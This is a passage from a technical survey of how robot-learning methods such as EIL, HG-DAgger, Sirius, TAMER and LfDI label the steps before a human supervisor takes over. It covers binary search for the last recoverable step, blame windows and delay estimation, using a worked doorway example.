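If a replay ends in failure, one can also ask how long the robot could still have been saved. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method that answers a similar question with few labels. In the paper, a state is irreversible if the robot cannot get back from it to its starting conditions without outside help, for example after pushing an object off a table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, because if the robot could get back from the later state, it could have got back from the earlier one too. A run therefore consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, which may be empty, and finding the boundary between them is enough to label every state in the run.

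To find the boundary by binary search, one asks whether the middle state is reversible. If it is, the boundary lies in the later half, and if not, it lies in the earlier half. Each answer halves the number of possibilities, so a run of T steps takes about log₂ T questions. That is about 9 for a run of 500 steps, and doubling the length adds one more. In a maze with episodes of 500 steps, Xie and colleagues needed about 3,260 answers to label 200,000 states, or roughly eight per episode.

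The same search works for the last recoverable step if the question is whether any supervisor could still save the robot. Someone who could save it from step 30 could also have saved it from step 20, by letting it carry on to step 30 and stepping in then. In the doorway example, step 0 is recoverable and the fall at step 38 is not, so the last recoverable step is somewhere from 0 to 37. Five questions find it:

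| Step checked | Could a supervisor still save the robot? | Possible last recoverable steps |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Yes | 19–37 |
| 28 | Yes | 28–37 |
| 33 | Yes | 33–37 |
| 35 | No | 33–34 |
| 34 | Yes | 34 |

This search has to run on the replay because the logs ending at steps 17 and 30 do not contain the boundary. A successful takeover proves that the robot was still recoverable at that moment and at every earlier step. If the replays from both takeovers lead to the same fall, the search finds the boundary at step 34 for both. One supervisor took over 17 steps before it and the other 4 steps before it. The smaller margin suggests a later takeover, but it does not show whether the robot had already made its mistake or whether anyone could have seen it.

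The last recoverable step, after which the policy can no longer recover alone, can come long before anything looks badly wrong. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues let a failing policy continue unaided, and in the runs where the robot dropped an object, this step came a median of 34 steps before the drop. A takeover shortly before the drop might therefore look early even though it came after the last recoverable step.

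The search can also go wrong if the available help is limited. The argument about waiting until step 30 assumes a supervisor who can choose when to act. A scripted manoeuvre starts immediately, so it might work at one moment, fail a little later and then work again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failed runs closely and found this kind of pattern in 8 of them with a scripted recovery, but in none when the policy continued. A binary search on such a run can settle on the wrong boundary, so checking every saved state is safer if there is enough computing time.

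Wrong answers are another risk, because an early mistake sends the search into the wrong half of the run. Xie and colleagues used perfect answers from a simulator in their main experiments, then tested the effect of wrong ones. To compensate for errors, they asked about a group of neighbouring states each time and took the majority answer. With groups of ten, the robot still solved the maze 60% of the time when a fifth of the answers about irreversible states were wrong, and 80% of the time when a fifth of the answers about reversible states near the edge were wrong. Asking about groups multiplies the number of questions by the group size, but the total still grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

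A simulator can test whether a state was recoverable by restoring it and trying to recover. This does not always require a saved snapshot. *RoboRecover* resets the simulated task and replays the recorded actions up to the chosen state. For a physical robot, the answer has to come from a person or a trained detector. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) found that a simple classifier could recognise irreversible states from an existing image model's visual features, but that such detectors did not carry over to quite different kinds of task.

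If a person is answering the questions anyway, the engineer can use the same search to find the first visible error by asking whether anything has gone wrong yet. This separates anticipatory takeovers from reactive ones without a simulator. In the log that ends at step 16, the last frame looks fine, so one question is enough to show that the takeover at step 17 was anticipatory. In the log that ends at step 29, it takes about five questions to find that the error first appears at step 25, so the takeover at step 30 was reactive. The search is reliable only if an error stays visible once it appears, which is not true of a wobble that the robot corrects by itself. People who know that a takeover is coming may also see trouble in frames that looked normal at the time, so the engineer should mix in clips from runs without a takeover.

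## Marking a fixed stretch of steps before the takeover

Judging takeovers one at a time requires a replay, a stored copy of the policy or someone's attention, and many training systems instead apply the same rule to every takeover. Some rules mark a single step, others mark or discard a window of steps, and others ignore everything the policy did. All are easy to program, but none suits every kind of takeover.

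### Marking one step or none

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, train a simulated car with ordinary rewards and add a penalty only at the step where control changes:

new reward at step t = ordinary reward + r_pen, if the supervisor controls step t and the policy controlled step t − 1

Later steps get no penalty because the supervisor is driving by then, and Wu and colleagues do not regard the states a supervisor drives through as unfavourable. They set r_pen to −10, the same as the penalty for a collision, no matter how close a crash was when the supervisor took over.

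In the doorway example, the rule penalises steps 17, 22, 30 and 34, but not the wrong turn at step 20. The logged action at each penalised step is the supervisor's. The rule marks the state in which the supervisor took over and relies on a learned value function to pass some of the penalty back to earlier steps. An engineer could instead penalise the policy's last action before the takeover, but that would penalise the wrong turn only if the supervisor took over at step 21.

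The simulated car learned much faster with human guidance than without it. However, two of the rival algorithms Wu and colleagues tested also penalised takeovers, so comparing with them does not show how much the penalty helped.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) marks no steps as bad and trains the policy only on the supervisor's steps. After the takeover at step 30, steps 0 to 29 are therefore left out of the training data. This avoids marking a harmless earlier step as bad, but it also discards the evidence that the turn was wrong. Only the supervisor who steps in at step 17 demonstrates the correct turn. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks in which the supervisor cannot spot danger and react quickly.

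They do use the timing of takeovers to help identify states where the policy is unreliable, though not which of its actions were wrong. Their policy is a group of neural networks, and they measure its uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. The system records this uncertainty at every takeover and averages the last quarter of the readings, which come from the best-trained versions of the policy. Any state where the uncertainty exceeds this average counts as risky.

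Training only on the supervisor's steps also makes the result depend on how well people drive just after taking over. *Q-OIL* scored human actions on a scale where 1 is the best available action and higher numbers mean more delay in reaching the goal. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91, while actions during takeovers averaged 3.16. People may find it harder to start from wherever the robot has left them.

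### Expert Intervention Learning

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues first set out in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), uses every step in the log. It assumes a supervisor who steps in as soon as the robot's behaviour is no longer good enough. Two fractions, α_L and α_E, determine the labels:

- **Good enough:** the first 1 − α_L of the policy's part of the run, because the supervisor watched it and did not step in.
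- **Bad:** the last α_L of the policy's part. The first α_E of the supervisor's part can also count as bad, because even a good driver may need a few steps to get out of a bad place.
- **Intervention:** every step of the supervisor's part, which the policy should imitate.

Suppose the policy drives for 50 steps and the supervisor for the next 20, with α_L at 0.3 and α_E at 0.1. Steps 0 to 34 are good enough, steps 35 to 51 are bad, and steps 50 to 69 are interventions. Steps 50 and 51 are labeled both bad and interventions, and the next part of the method shows why these labels are compatible.

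EIL learns a score function, C(s, a), which gives a cost to each action in each state. The policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Unlike a value function, the score does not estimate future reward. It only has to satisfy three kinds of constraint, one for each label, where B is a fixed threshold:

good enough: C(s, a) ≤ B

bad: C(s, a) > B

intervention: C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every other action a′

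The first two constraints compare a cost with the threshold B, and the third compares it with the costs of the alternatives. The supervisor's action at step 50 can therefore have a cost above B and still have the lowest cost of the available actions. For example, when the robot is at the edge of a stair, where it should not be, braking hard is the best action.

Counting how many constraints a score function breaks gives little guidance for training, because a small change to the function usually leaves the count the same. Spencer and colleagues replace each constraint with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation:

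good enough: max(0, C(s, a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − C(s, a))

intervention: the sum of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) over all other actions a′

Training minimises the first two losses plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1. A good-enough step with a cost of 0.4 then adds 0.4 to the total, and one with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. A bad step with a cost of −0.3 adds 0.3. If the supervisor's action has a cost of 0.1 and the two alternatives have costs of −0.2 and 0.5, that step adds 0.3, all from the alternative with a cost of −0.2.

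As written, these losses are zero for a function that gives everything a cost of exactly B, even though that function cannot tell a good step from a bad one. An implementation of EIL should therefore require a margin m, so that good-enough steps must cost less than B − m, bad steps more than B + m, and the supervisor's action at least m less than the other actions.

### Why the window was fifteen steps

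Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a car one-tenth of normal size. At every step, the car compares 64 possible paths, each 15 steps (about 3 metres) long, and takes one step along the path with the lowest penalty. The penalty depends on whether the path crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, how close it comes to an obstacle and how far it strays from the planned route.

They set α_L so that the last 15 steps before each takeover counted as bad. They chose 15 to match the length of these paths rather than the supervisor's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. When the car reaches a bad place, that place has usually been on its chosen path for about 15 steps, and each of those choices helped take it there. They set α_E to 0, which worked well with a skilled driver.

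Because α_L is a fraction, the engineer has to recalculate it for each run. Fifteen steps are 30% of a 50-step run but 21% of a 70-step run. If α_L stayed the same, the window would grow with the length of the run, although neither the planner nor the supervisor had changed.

The argument from path length assumes that the supervisor waits until the car reaches the bad place. If the supervisor takes over five steps earlier, the bad place has been on the car's path for only ten steps, and the first five marks fall on choices that were not yet leading there. The argument also does not apply to a policy that picks one action at a time without planning a path, for which the supervisor's delay is a more natural basis for the window.

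*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) also arrives at 15, but from human reaction time. The operator took about two seconds to respond when a robot arm went wrong, and the arm takes roughly 15 actions in that time. The match is a coincidence, because the car's figure describes its planner. Neither reason justifies using 15 on a faster robot.

### What happened to the car

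In the main test with a real car and a human supervisor, the car learned to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. Each method got 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. The first two columns of numbers show how many steps the car took before it consistently avoided collisions, and the last two describe how it drove after all 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how fast the steering angle changes.

| Driver | Supervisor's steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
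|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL took longer than HG-DAgger to learn to avoid collisions, needing about 40% more of the supervisor's steps and twice as many steps overall. By the end, though, its driving was 38% less jerky. HG-DAgger's training data was mostly abrupt recoveries, and the car learned to weave. EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor had not interrupted. Behaviour cloning produced the smoothest driving, but the car never learned to avoid collisions.

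The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from marking the 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because Spencer and colleagues made two changes to HG-DAgger at once. EIL marks those steps as bad and also approves the rest. Approval alone might explain much of the smoother steering.

EIL did better in simulation, where it beat the other methods on both step counts, in a straight hallway and at the corner. But the simulated supervisor was unusually easy to learn from. It judged the car with a score function of the same form as the learner's, using the same features, and took over whenever the car's chosen path scored worse than a threshold, B_E. It reacted instantly and never changed its standards.

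Spencer and colleagues also varied B_E to find out how readily a supervisor should intervene. At −1, the supervisor stepped in over small faults, and at 1 it tolerated large ones. An intermediate setting worked best, with the lowest error and the least driving for the supervisor. The eager supervisor had to drive more and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from. If it objected to everything, the method would become behaviour cloning. The passive supervisor gave the car too few corrections and demonstrations, and the car would learn nothing from a supervisor who never objected.

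The fixed window may partly explain why taking over early did not help. EIL marked the 15 steps before the takeover as bad, whether the supervisor objected to a slight drift or an imminent crash. More of those steps were probably fine when the supervisor objected to a slight drift.

### The doorway with a ten-step window

Ten steps is the window that Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, use for robot arms. With EIL's labels, a window of this length gives the following result for the four supervisors at the doorway:

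| Takeover at step | Good enough | Bad | Harmless steps marked bad | Label on the wrong turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0–6 | 7–16 | 10 | Not in the policy's part |
| 22 | 0–11 | 12–21 | 8 | Bad |
| 30 | 0–19 | 20–29 | 0 | Bad |
| 34 | 0–23 | 24–33 | 0 | Good enough |

Only the takeover at step 30 gets the right labels, because its lag happens to equal the length of the window. At step 17, all ten marks fall on a sound approach to the door. At step 22, the window covers the wrong turn but also eight harmless steps before it. At step 34, the window starts four steps too late, so EIL trains the policy to treat the turn and the three steps after it as acceptable.

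When a takeover follows the error, the error gets approval if the window is shorter than the lag. If the window is longer, the number of harmless steps marked is the window minus the lag, as long as the run has that many steps.

Changing the length of the window therefore exchanges one kind of mistake for another:

| Window | Harmless steps marked after takeovers at 17, 22, 30 and 34 | Takeovers after which the wrong turn gets a mark |
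|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 22 |
| 10 steps | 10, 8, 0, 0 | 22, 30 |
| 15 steps | 15, 13, 5, 1 | 22, 30, 34 |

The 15-step window marks the wrong turn in all three runs that contain it, but it also marks 34 harmless steps across the four runs, compared with 8 for the five-step window. Changing the window's length does not help with the takeover at step 17.

These mistakes can partly cancel out when the system trains on many runs together. Suppose all four runs are pooled with a ten-step window, and the score function can give each numbered step its own cost. With a margin in the losses, each step's cost follows its majority label. The wrong turn is labeled bad in two runs and good enough in one, so its cost is above the threshold. Steps 17 to 19 are labeled bad in one run and good enough in two, so their costs are below it. Steps 12 to 16 are tied, and the earlier approach is safely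 good enough. The pooled labels are much better than those from most individual runs.

This works because the supervisors took over at different times. If they had all taken over at step 34, the system would have marked the wrong turn as acceptable in every run, and if they had all taken over at step 17, it would have marked the same ten harmless steps as bad each time. A consistent supervisor therefore helps only if the window matches that supervisor's timing, because otherwise the labels are wrong in the same way every time.

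Runs without a takeover also help, because EIL labels all of their steps good enough. Once the robot sometimes gets through the door unaided, the labels from those runs outweigh stray bad labels on the approach to the door. A long window does the most harm early in training, when there may be no such runs.

### Discarding the window

An engineer can also leave the window out of training without calling it bad. Liu and colleagues do this in their system, Sirius, which trains a policy by behaviour cloning and gives each recorded action a weight that sets how much it counts. Sirius sorts steps into four classes: full demonstrations, the supervisor's steps during takeovers, the 15 policy steps before each takeover, and all other policy steps. The weight of each class is

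weight = share the class should have in training ÷ share it has in the data

The supervisor's steps should make up half of the training, and the steps before a takeover none of it. Demonstrations keep the same share as in the data, and the other policy steps make up the rest. If the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% supervisor's steps, 10% steps before takeovers and 60% other policy steps, the weights are 1, 5, 0 and 0.5.

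With a weight of zero, the policy neither imitates these steps nor learns to avoid them, but it still imitates its own steps outside the window. If Sirius used a ten-step window at the doorway, the wrong turn would fall outside the window for the takeover at step 34, and the policy would imitate that turn at half weight. Sirius's actual 15-step window would just include the turn. HG-DAgger avoids this problem because it never trains the policy to imitate its own steps.

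When Liu and colleagues gave the steps before a takeover the same weight as other policy steps, performance fell on both simulated tasks, so excluding those steps did help. They also tried something closer to marking, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called implicit Q-learning. It received a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each state during a takeover and −0.25 for each state in the window before one. It did worse than Sirius on the same data. They suggest that the algorithm had trouble learning values because every run in the data ended in success, with the supervisor's help where necessary. So the result is weak evidence against marking in general. Each task also had only one operator, so a window based on that person's reactions might not suit anyone else.

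Other systems reduce the weight gradually. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot that came second in the real-world final of the LeHome Challenge, a clothes-folding competition. Training gave the supervisor's corrections the highest weight and the policy's ordinary steps a low one. That low weight fell to zero over the five seconds (about 100 steps) before each takeover, to avoid reinforcing the movements that had led to the failure. Larchenko calls the scheme a crude substitute for a learned estimate of how good each action was. He did not test it separately, so the robot's second place is not evidence that the scheme helped.

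A gradual change makes sense if the steps closest to the takeover are the most suspect. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the same idea to marking. Over a stretch of policy steps before the takeover, it corrects the estimated values of later actions more strongly, treating earlier ones as weaker evidence of a fault. This protects harmless early actions but works badly when the takeover comes late. If the correction increased over the ten steps before the takeover at step 30, it would be strongest at step 29, when the robot was already heading for the stair, and weakest at the wrong turn.

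*DexHiL* (2026), a system for training robot hands, discards much more. When a run includes takeovers, it keeps only the part from the last takeover to the end of the task. This keeps all earlier mistakes out of the training data, however long the supervisor waited. But if the supervisor stepped in twice, the system also discards the first correction and all the competent work before it.

The windows in these systems differ far more in length than the numbers of steps suggest:

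| System | Stretch before the takeover | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | 15 steps, about 3 m of driving | Marked bad |
| Xia and colleagues | 10 steps | Marked undesirable |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 steps, about 2 s | Weight of zero |
| Larchenko | About 100 steps, 5 s | Weight falls to zero |
| *DexHiL* | Everything before the last takeover | Discarded |

Xia and colleagues recorded their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second. If the policy ran at the same rate, its ten-step window covered half a second. Drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator had an average lag longer than half a second, even for the sharpest faults.

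### When discarding is safer

Marking can help most when takeovers reliably follow mistakes. Xia and colleagues had operators step in to correct failures, then trained the policy to make the ten actions before each takeover less likely and the operators' actions more likely. Average success across four simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%. Two methods that only imitated recorded actions, including one that gave extra weight to the operators' actions, reached 39% and 39.5%. On a real robot inserting a part, success rose from 65% to 85%, though over only 20 trials. The method also limited how far the policy could move from its starting point, which the imitation methods did not do, so the marks may not account for the whole difference.

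Mistaken marks do more harm under this method because it gives an action marked as undesirable more weight when the current policy would still do something similar. This helps correct a wrong turn that the robot keeps making. But with the takeover at step 17, the marked actions are a sound approach to the door, which the policy also keeps making, so the method would push hard against behaviour it should keep.

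Larchenko has a more general objection to pushing a policy away from bad actions. Only a tiny proportion of a robot's possible movements are sensible, so a policy that moves away from one bad action will usually end up at another. Giving more weight to good actions keeps the policy among movements that work, but makes it less likely to discover new ones. Larchenko presents this as a personal bet, and Xia and colleagues' results suggest that limiting how far the policy moves can reduce the risk. The objection is also weaker for EIL's car, which always chooses from the same 64 paths.

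People's reasons for taking over also matter. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite a study of everyday driving in which most takeovers were voluntary adjustments, such as changing speed for a curve. A driver who takes over to slow down a little later is not correcting a mistake, so marking the preceding steps as bad would overstate the complaint. Schwager and colleagues also decided against methods such as EIL for their system because they did not expect ordinary drivers to take over consistently enough.

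Discarding is therefore safer when many takeovers are anticipatory or reflect preferences, or when the lag varies widely and nobody has classified the individual cases. For the takeover at step 17, discarding the previous ten steps loses a little good driving, which other runs can probably replace, whereas marking those steps as bad could teach the robot to stay away from the door. For the takeover at step 30, discarding is the weaker option because it stops the policy from practising the wrong turn but does not teach it to avoid that turn, and the supervisor's recovery begins too late to show the right one.

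Marking the window is the only way to use an emergency stop with no human driving after it. If the engineer discards the window, only the policy's earlier driving remains, and the system learns nothing about what went wrong.

The best length for the window also depends on whether the engineer discards the steps or marks them as bad. Discarding a 15-step window removes the wrong turn from all three doorway runs that contain it, but it also removes 34 harmless steps, which the policy then does not practise. Marking the same window would label all 34 as bad. An engineer who marks steps therefore needs a window close to the actual lag, while one who discards them can use a window long enough for the slowest supervisor, provided that enough other runs show the robot approaching the door.

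## Correcting the marks when the takeover came late

A late takeover affects both the marks and the supervisor's corrections. When the supervisor takes over at step 30, the steps just before are consequences of the wrong turn, so a window that is too short misses the turn. The supervisor also starts from a position that a good policy would never reach, so they demonstrate how to get away from the stair instead of how to turn at the doorway.

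Zhu and colleagues measured how lag affects learning from the corrections alone. They used Humanoid, a simulated human-like body too difficult for a person to control, so a trained policy played the expert. They ran HG-DAgger on three data sets of equal size that differed in how late the expert took over. Average reward was 4,165 with a low delay, 3,714 with an average one and 3,343 with a high one. Runs ended early about three times as often with the high delay as with the low one. HG-DAgger marks nothing as bad, so wrong marks cannot explain the drop.

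An operator can partly make up for a late takeover. In *RaC* (2025), a method for collecting takeover data on long tasks, operators first recover the robot and then demonstrate the correct behaviour. If the supervisor who took over at step 30 backed the robot up to the doorway and made the turn properly, the log would contain a correct turn despite the delay, but it still wouldn't show which of the policy's own steps was wrong.

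### Spreading the blame over several steps

Researchers faced the same problem when people trained software by pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. By the time someone presses a key, a fast system has taken several more actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, deal with this in a method called TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the best prediction. TAMER assumes that each key press refers to a single step and divides the credit, or blame, according to how likely each recent step is to be that one:

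credit of a step = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t_end to x = t_start

Here f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and the step began t_start seconds before the key press and ended t_end seconds before it. The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, because they assume nobody reacts faster than that.

To apply the formula to the takeover at step 30, suppose that the doorway robot takes ten steps a second. The wrong turn then lies between 0.9 and 1.0 seconds before the takeover. If every delay within a range is equally likely, the blame falls as follows:

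| Assumed delay | Steps blamed | Approach (0–19) | Wrong turn (20) | Consequences (21–29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.6 s | 24–27 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 18–21 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 15–24 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Knox and Stone used the range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in one of their experiments. It may suit someone with a finger on a key, but it is too short for this takeover. The other two ranges have the correct average delay of about one second but still assign half of the blame to the harmless approach.

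TAMER can correct this because it adjusts its predictions for the steps together until their weighted sum matches the feedback, instead of marking each step separately. If the trainer praises the approach on other attempts, the model can learn that other steps were at fault. But takeovers have no equivalent of praise, and TAMER learns nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may not be paying attention. An engineer who spreads blame from takeovers in this way therefore needs another source of approval, such as EIL's assumption that uninterrupted steps are good enough.

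Nineteen people trained simulated cars, which acted about every 150 milliseconds, to rock their way up a hill. Over twenty episodes, these cars earned more reward on average than cars that learned from the task's own rewards. Knox and Stone did not test a version without the spreading, so the experiments do not show how much it helped.

### Backtracking from the takeover

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, bring the delay into the definition of a takeover. In their model, the supervisor steps in at step t because of what the vehicle did at step t − k\*, where k\* is an unknown reaction delay. Their remedy, called backtracking, rewrites the policy's actions. It assumes that the policy was still acting acceptably M steps before the takeover, and it replaces the actions after that point with a gradual change towards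 the supervisor's first action. If the change is linear, then

new action at step t − j = a\*_t + (j/M) × (a_{t−M} − a\*_t)

where a\*_t is the supervisor's action at the takeover and a_{t−M} is the policy's action M steps earlier.

Suppose the doorway requires a left turn, the robot is steering straight ahead at step 19, and the supervisor steers 22 degrees left at step 30. If M is 11, the rewritten action is 2 degrees left at step 20 and 12 degrees left at step 25. This removes the wrong turn, but the left turn the policy learns is still too slight. If M is 10, the calculation starts from step 20 and treats the wrong turn as the last acceptable action.

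Bi and colleagues also reduce the effect of delay by splitting the policy in two. The upper part predicts a sub-goal, a compact description of where the vehicle should be k steps later, and the lower part picks an action to get there. During training, the sub-goal is the place the vehicle actually reached. If k is large enough, the supervisor has brought the vehicle back by then, so the sub-goal is sound even though the takeover was late. For the wrong turn at step 20, a k of 5 would give the robot's position at step 25, when it is still heading for the stair. A k of 15 would give its position at step 35, five steps into the supervisor's recovery.

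Distant sub-goals are harder for the lower part to follow. In a driving simulator that recorded four frames a second, k = 5 (1.25 seconds) worked best of the five settings tested. The car went longest without a takeover when Bi and colleagues combined sub-goals with backtracking. They acknowledge that backtracking is a heuristic, and its central assumption is that M is chosen correctly.

### Asking how late each takeover was

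Backtracking and TAMER apply the same delay, or the same distribution of delays, to every takeover. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the supervisor about each one. The supervisor can answer right after the takeover or once all the data is in, and chooses from four levels:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
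| 2 | A serious mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, a substantial slowdown, or a clear missed opportunity |
| 3 | Failure is certain unless someone acts immediately |
| 4 | The vehicle has crashed, or the supervisor cannot prevent it |

These levels describe how close the failure was, so they measure lead more than lag. At the doorway, the takeover at step 22 would be level 1, the one at step 30 would be level 2 because the fall is eight steps away, and the one at step 34 would be level 3. None of these supervisors has to know that the mistake happened at step 20. The takeover at step 17 has no level, because even level 1 assumes a mistake.

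The levels fit Zhu and colleagues' model of a supervisor who adds up recent penalties. If c\* is the supervisor's private cost for an action in a state and α is the supervisor's tolerance, a takeover happens at step t when

c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t) > α

The reported level stands in for α, the supervisor's tolerance. A distracted supervisor has a high α and takes over late, but a single terrible action can exceed any tolerance at once. The model excludes mistakes made more than w steps earlier.

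LfDI compares whole stretches of w steps, so it does not need to identify which step in the window was bad. It labels stretch i as costlier than stretch j if i ended in a takeover, j did not, and α_i is at least as high as α_j. Under the model, a takeover at tolerance 3 means that the stretch's costs exceeded 3, while a stretch without a takeover at tolerance 2 cost no more than 2. If the takeover came at tolerance 1 and the uninterrupted stretch had tolerance 3, either stretch could have cost more, so LfDI does not rank that pair.

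A neural network then learns a cost c(s, a) for single actions that agrees with these comparisons. If C_i and C_j are the total learned costs of the two stretches, the predicted probability that i is costlier is

P(i costlier than j) = e^{C_i} / (e^{C_i} + e^{C_j})

When C_i is higher by 2, for example, the probability is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, which protects harmless steps. If the robot sometimes gets through the door unaided, the approach appears both in stretches that end in a takeover and in stretches that don't, so its cost cancels out. Training then assigns the difference to the wrong turn and the steps after it. If the robot never gets through unaided, the comparisons may not be enough to show that the approach is harmless.

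The comparisons also have trouble separating the turn from its consequences, since steps 21 to 29 always follow it. A second part of the training can help here. LfDI takes a recorded expert action a\*, adds random noise ε, and trains the network to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise:

cost loss = β × comparison loss + (c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)² + a penalty on large network weights

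If an expert has driven through the doorway in another run, a wrong turn there differs greatly from the expert's action and should get a high penalty.

The whole procedure has five stages:

1. Run a mediocre policy while the supervisor watches with a target tolerance in mind, takes over when the errors exceed it, and drives until it is safe to hand back control.
2. Retrain the policy on the supervisor's actions after every run, and raise the target tolerance after a set number of takeovers, to imitate a supervisor who is coming to trust the policy.
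3. Record the level of each takeover, and add some runs that nobody supervised, with level 4 for any that end in failure.
4. Train the cost function on pairs of stretches and on altered expert actions.
5. Train a new policy from scratch.

The last stage minimises

policy loss = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² + a penalty on large network weights

where π(s) is the policy's action. The middle term applies only where an expert action exists, while the cost term applies to every recorded state, including those before the takeover. That is how the policy gets guidance at step 20, where the late supervisor demonstrated nothing. But the loss counts the cost of each action separately and does not look ahead. If the cost function puts all the blame on steps 21 to 29, the policy has little reason to change its turn at step 20.

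### How well it worked

People supervised three simulated driving tasks. On the highway, the car had to travel as far as possible through traffic in 500 steps. At the roundabout, it had to leave at the second exit, and at the intersection, it had to turn left across traffic. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

Besides HG-DAgger and EIL, Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with two other ways of learning a cost function. The noisy-expert method used only the altered expert actions. The preference method added direct judgements of which of two stretches was worse, with at least as many judgements as LfDI had takeovers.

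| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: ended early | Intersection: completed | Intersection: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Noisy expert | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Preferences | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

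LfDI's advantage is very large on the highway, where supervisors took over more than 2,200 times, and moderate at the roundabout. At the intersection, its lead over EIL, measured by runs ended early, is at most one standard deviation. Other vehicles there often collided and blocked the road, which limited how well any method could do.

On Humanoid, with only 150 late takeovers, LfDI raised HG-DAgger's average reward from 3,344 to 3,863. That gain is about 60% of what HG-DAgger gained when the takeovers were prompt instead of late. The preference method reached 3,739, and the difference between it and LfDI is well within the spread of the results.

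EIL's failure on the highway is limited evidence about how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Zhu and colleagues first tried marking all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and also tried marking only the last 5 as bad and everything else as good. Both did poorly. In the version they settled on, they marked the steps outside the 30-step window as good and left the rest unlabelled. That version appears to have had no bad labels, which would explain why its cost function rated almost everything as acceptable. The two failed trials are better evidence, because they suggest that the 30 steps before a late takeover include too much harmless driving to mark them all as bad, and that 5 steps are too few.

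Part of LfDI's advantage came from the unsupervised runs. Without them, the highway distance fell to 833 units and half of the runs ended early, still much better than any competing method. The altered expert actions mattered more, because without them the car travelled only 381 units and nearly every run ended early. Comparing stretches is therefore not enough by itself.

All of these tests were in simulation. LfDI also assumes that everything the supervisor does after taking over is optimal and has zero cost, although the people in *Q-OIL* often left the robot farther from its goal.

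### Whether anyone can estimate the delay

Every method so far needs some information about the delay. An average, such as the one Liu and colleagues took from their operator, is a poor estimate of the delay in a single takeover, because even the same driver's delay varied widely in Mole and colleagues' simulator.

Some of the delay is also deliberate. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area by itself. Experienced operators gave it time to sort out its own problems and stepped in when it was clearly inefficient. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds whenever the robot got stuck against a wall. At ten steps a second, that is a lag of 100 to 200 steps, which could not be predicted from measured reaction times. Zhu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their supervisors, who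 sometimes noticed a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover.

Learning can tolerate a slightly wrong estimate of the delay. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained software to find its way through a maze with feedback from a simulated person. The feedback came zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but their method treated all three delays as equally likely. It still learned faster than the methods it was compared with. A simpler method that ignored the delay did no better than one that received no feedback. But the assumed range was correct and the average was off by only a fifth of a step, a much smaller error than mistaking a lag of ten steps for one of twenty.

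In a harder test of LfDI, Zhu and colleagues replaced the levels that supervisors reported with the target tolerances the supervisors had been given beforehand. The highway distance fell from 928 to 706, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. Accurate reports therefore matter a good deal, although LfDI still beat every rival method with these poor labels. The result also supports the idea that people know afterwards roughly how late they were. A novice in the operator study similarly remarked that the robot had not moved for some time and that an earlier takeover had been possible.

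An engineer can also look for the error step directly. *ProTracer* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed robot runs, defines the onset of a failure as the earliest deviation after which the robot never gets back on course. A missed grasp followed by a successful second attempt does not count. This definition requires a run that ends in failure, so it does not fit a run that a takeover rescued. The engineer can still apply it to unsupervised failures, or to a replay of the run without the takeover, and then count the steps from the onset to the takeover.

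### When the estimate is too long

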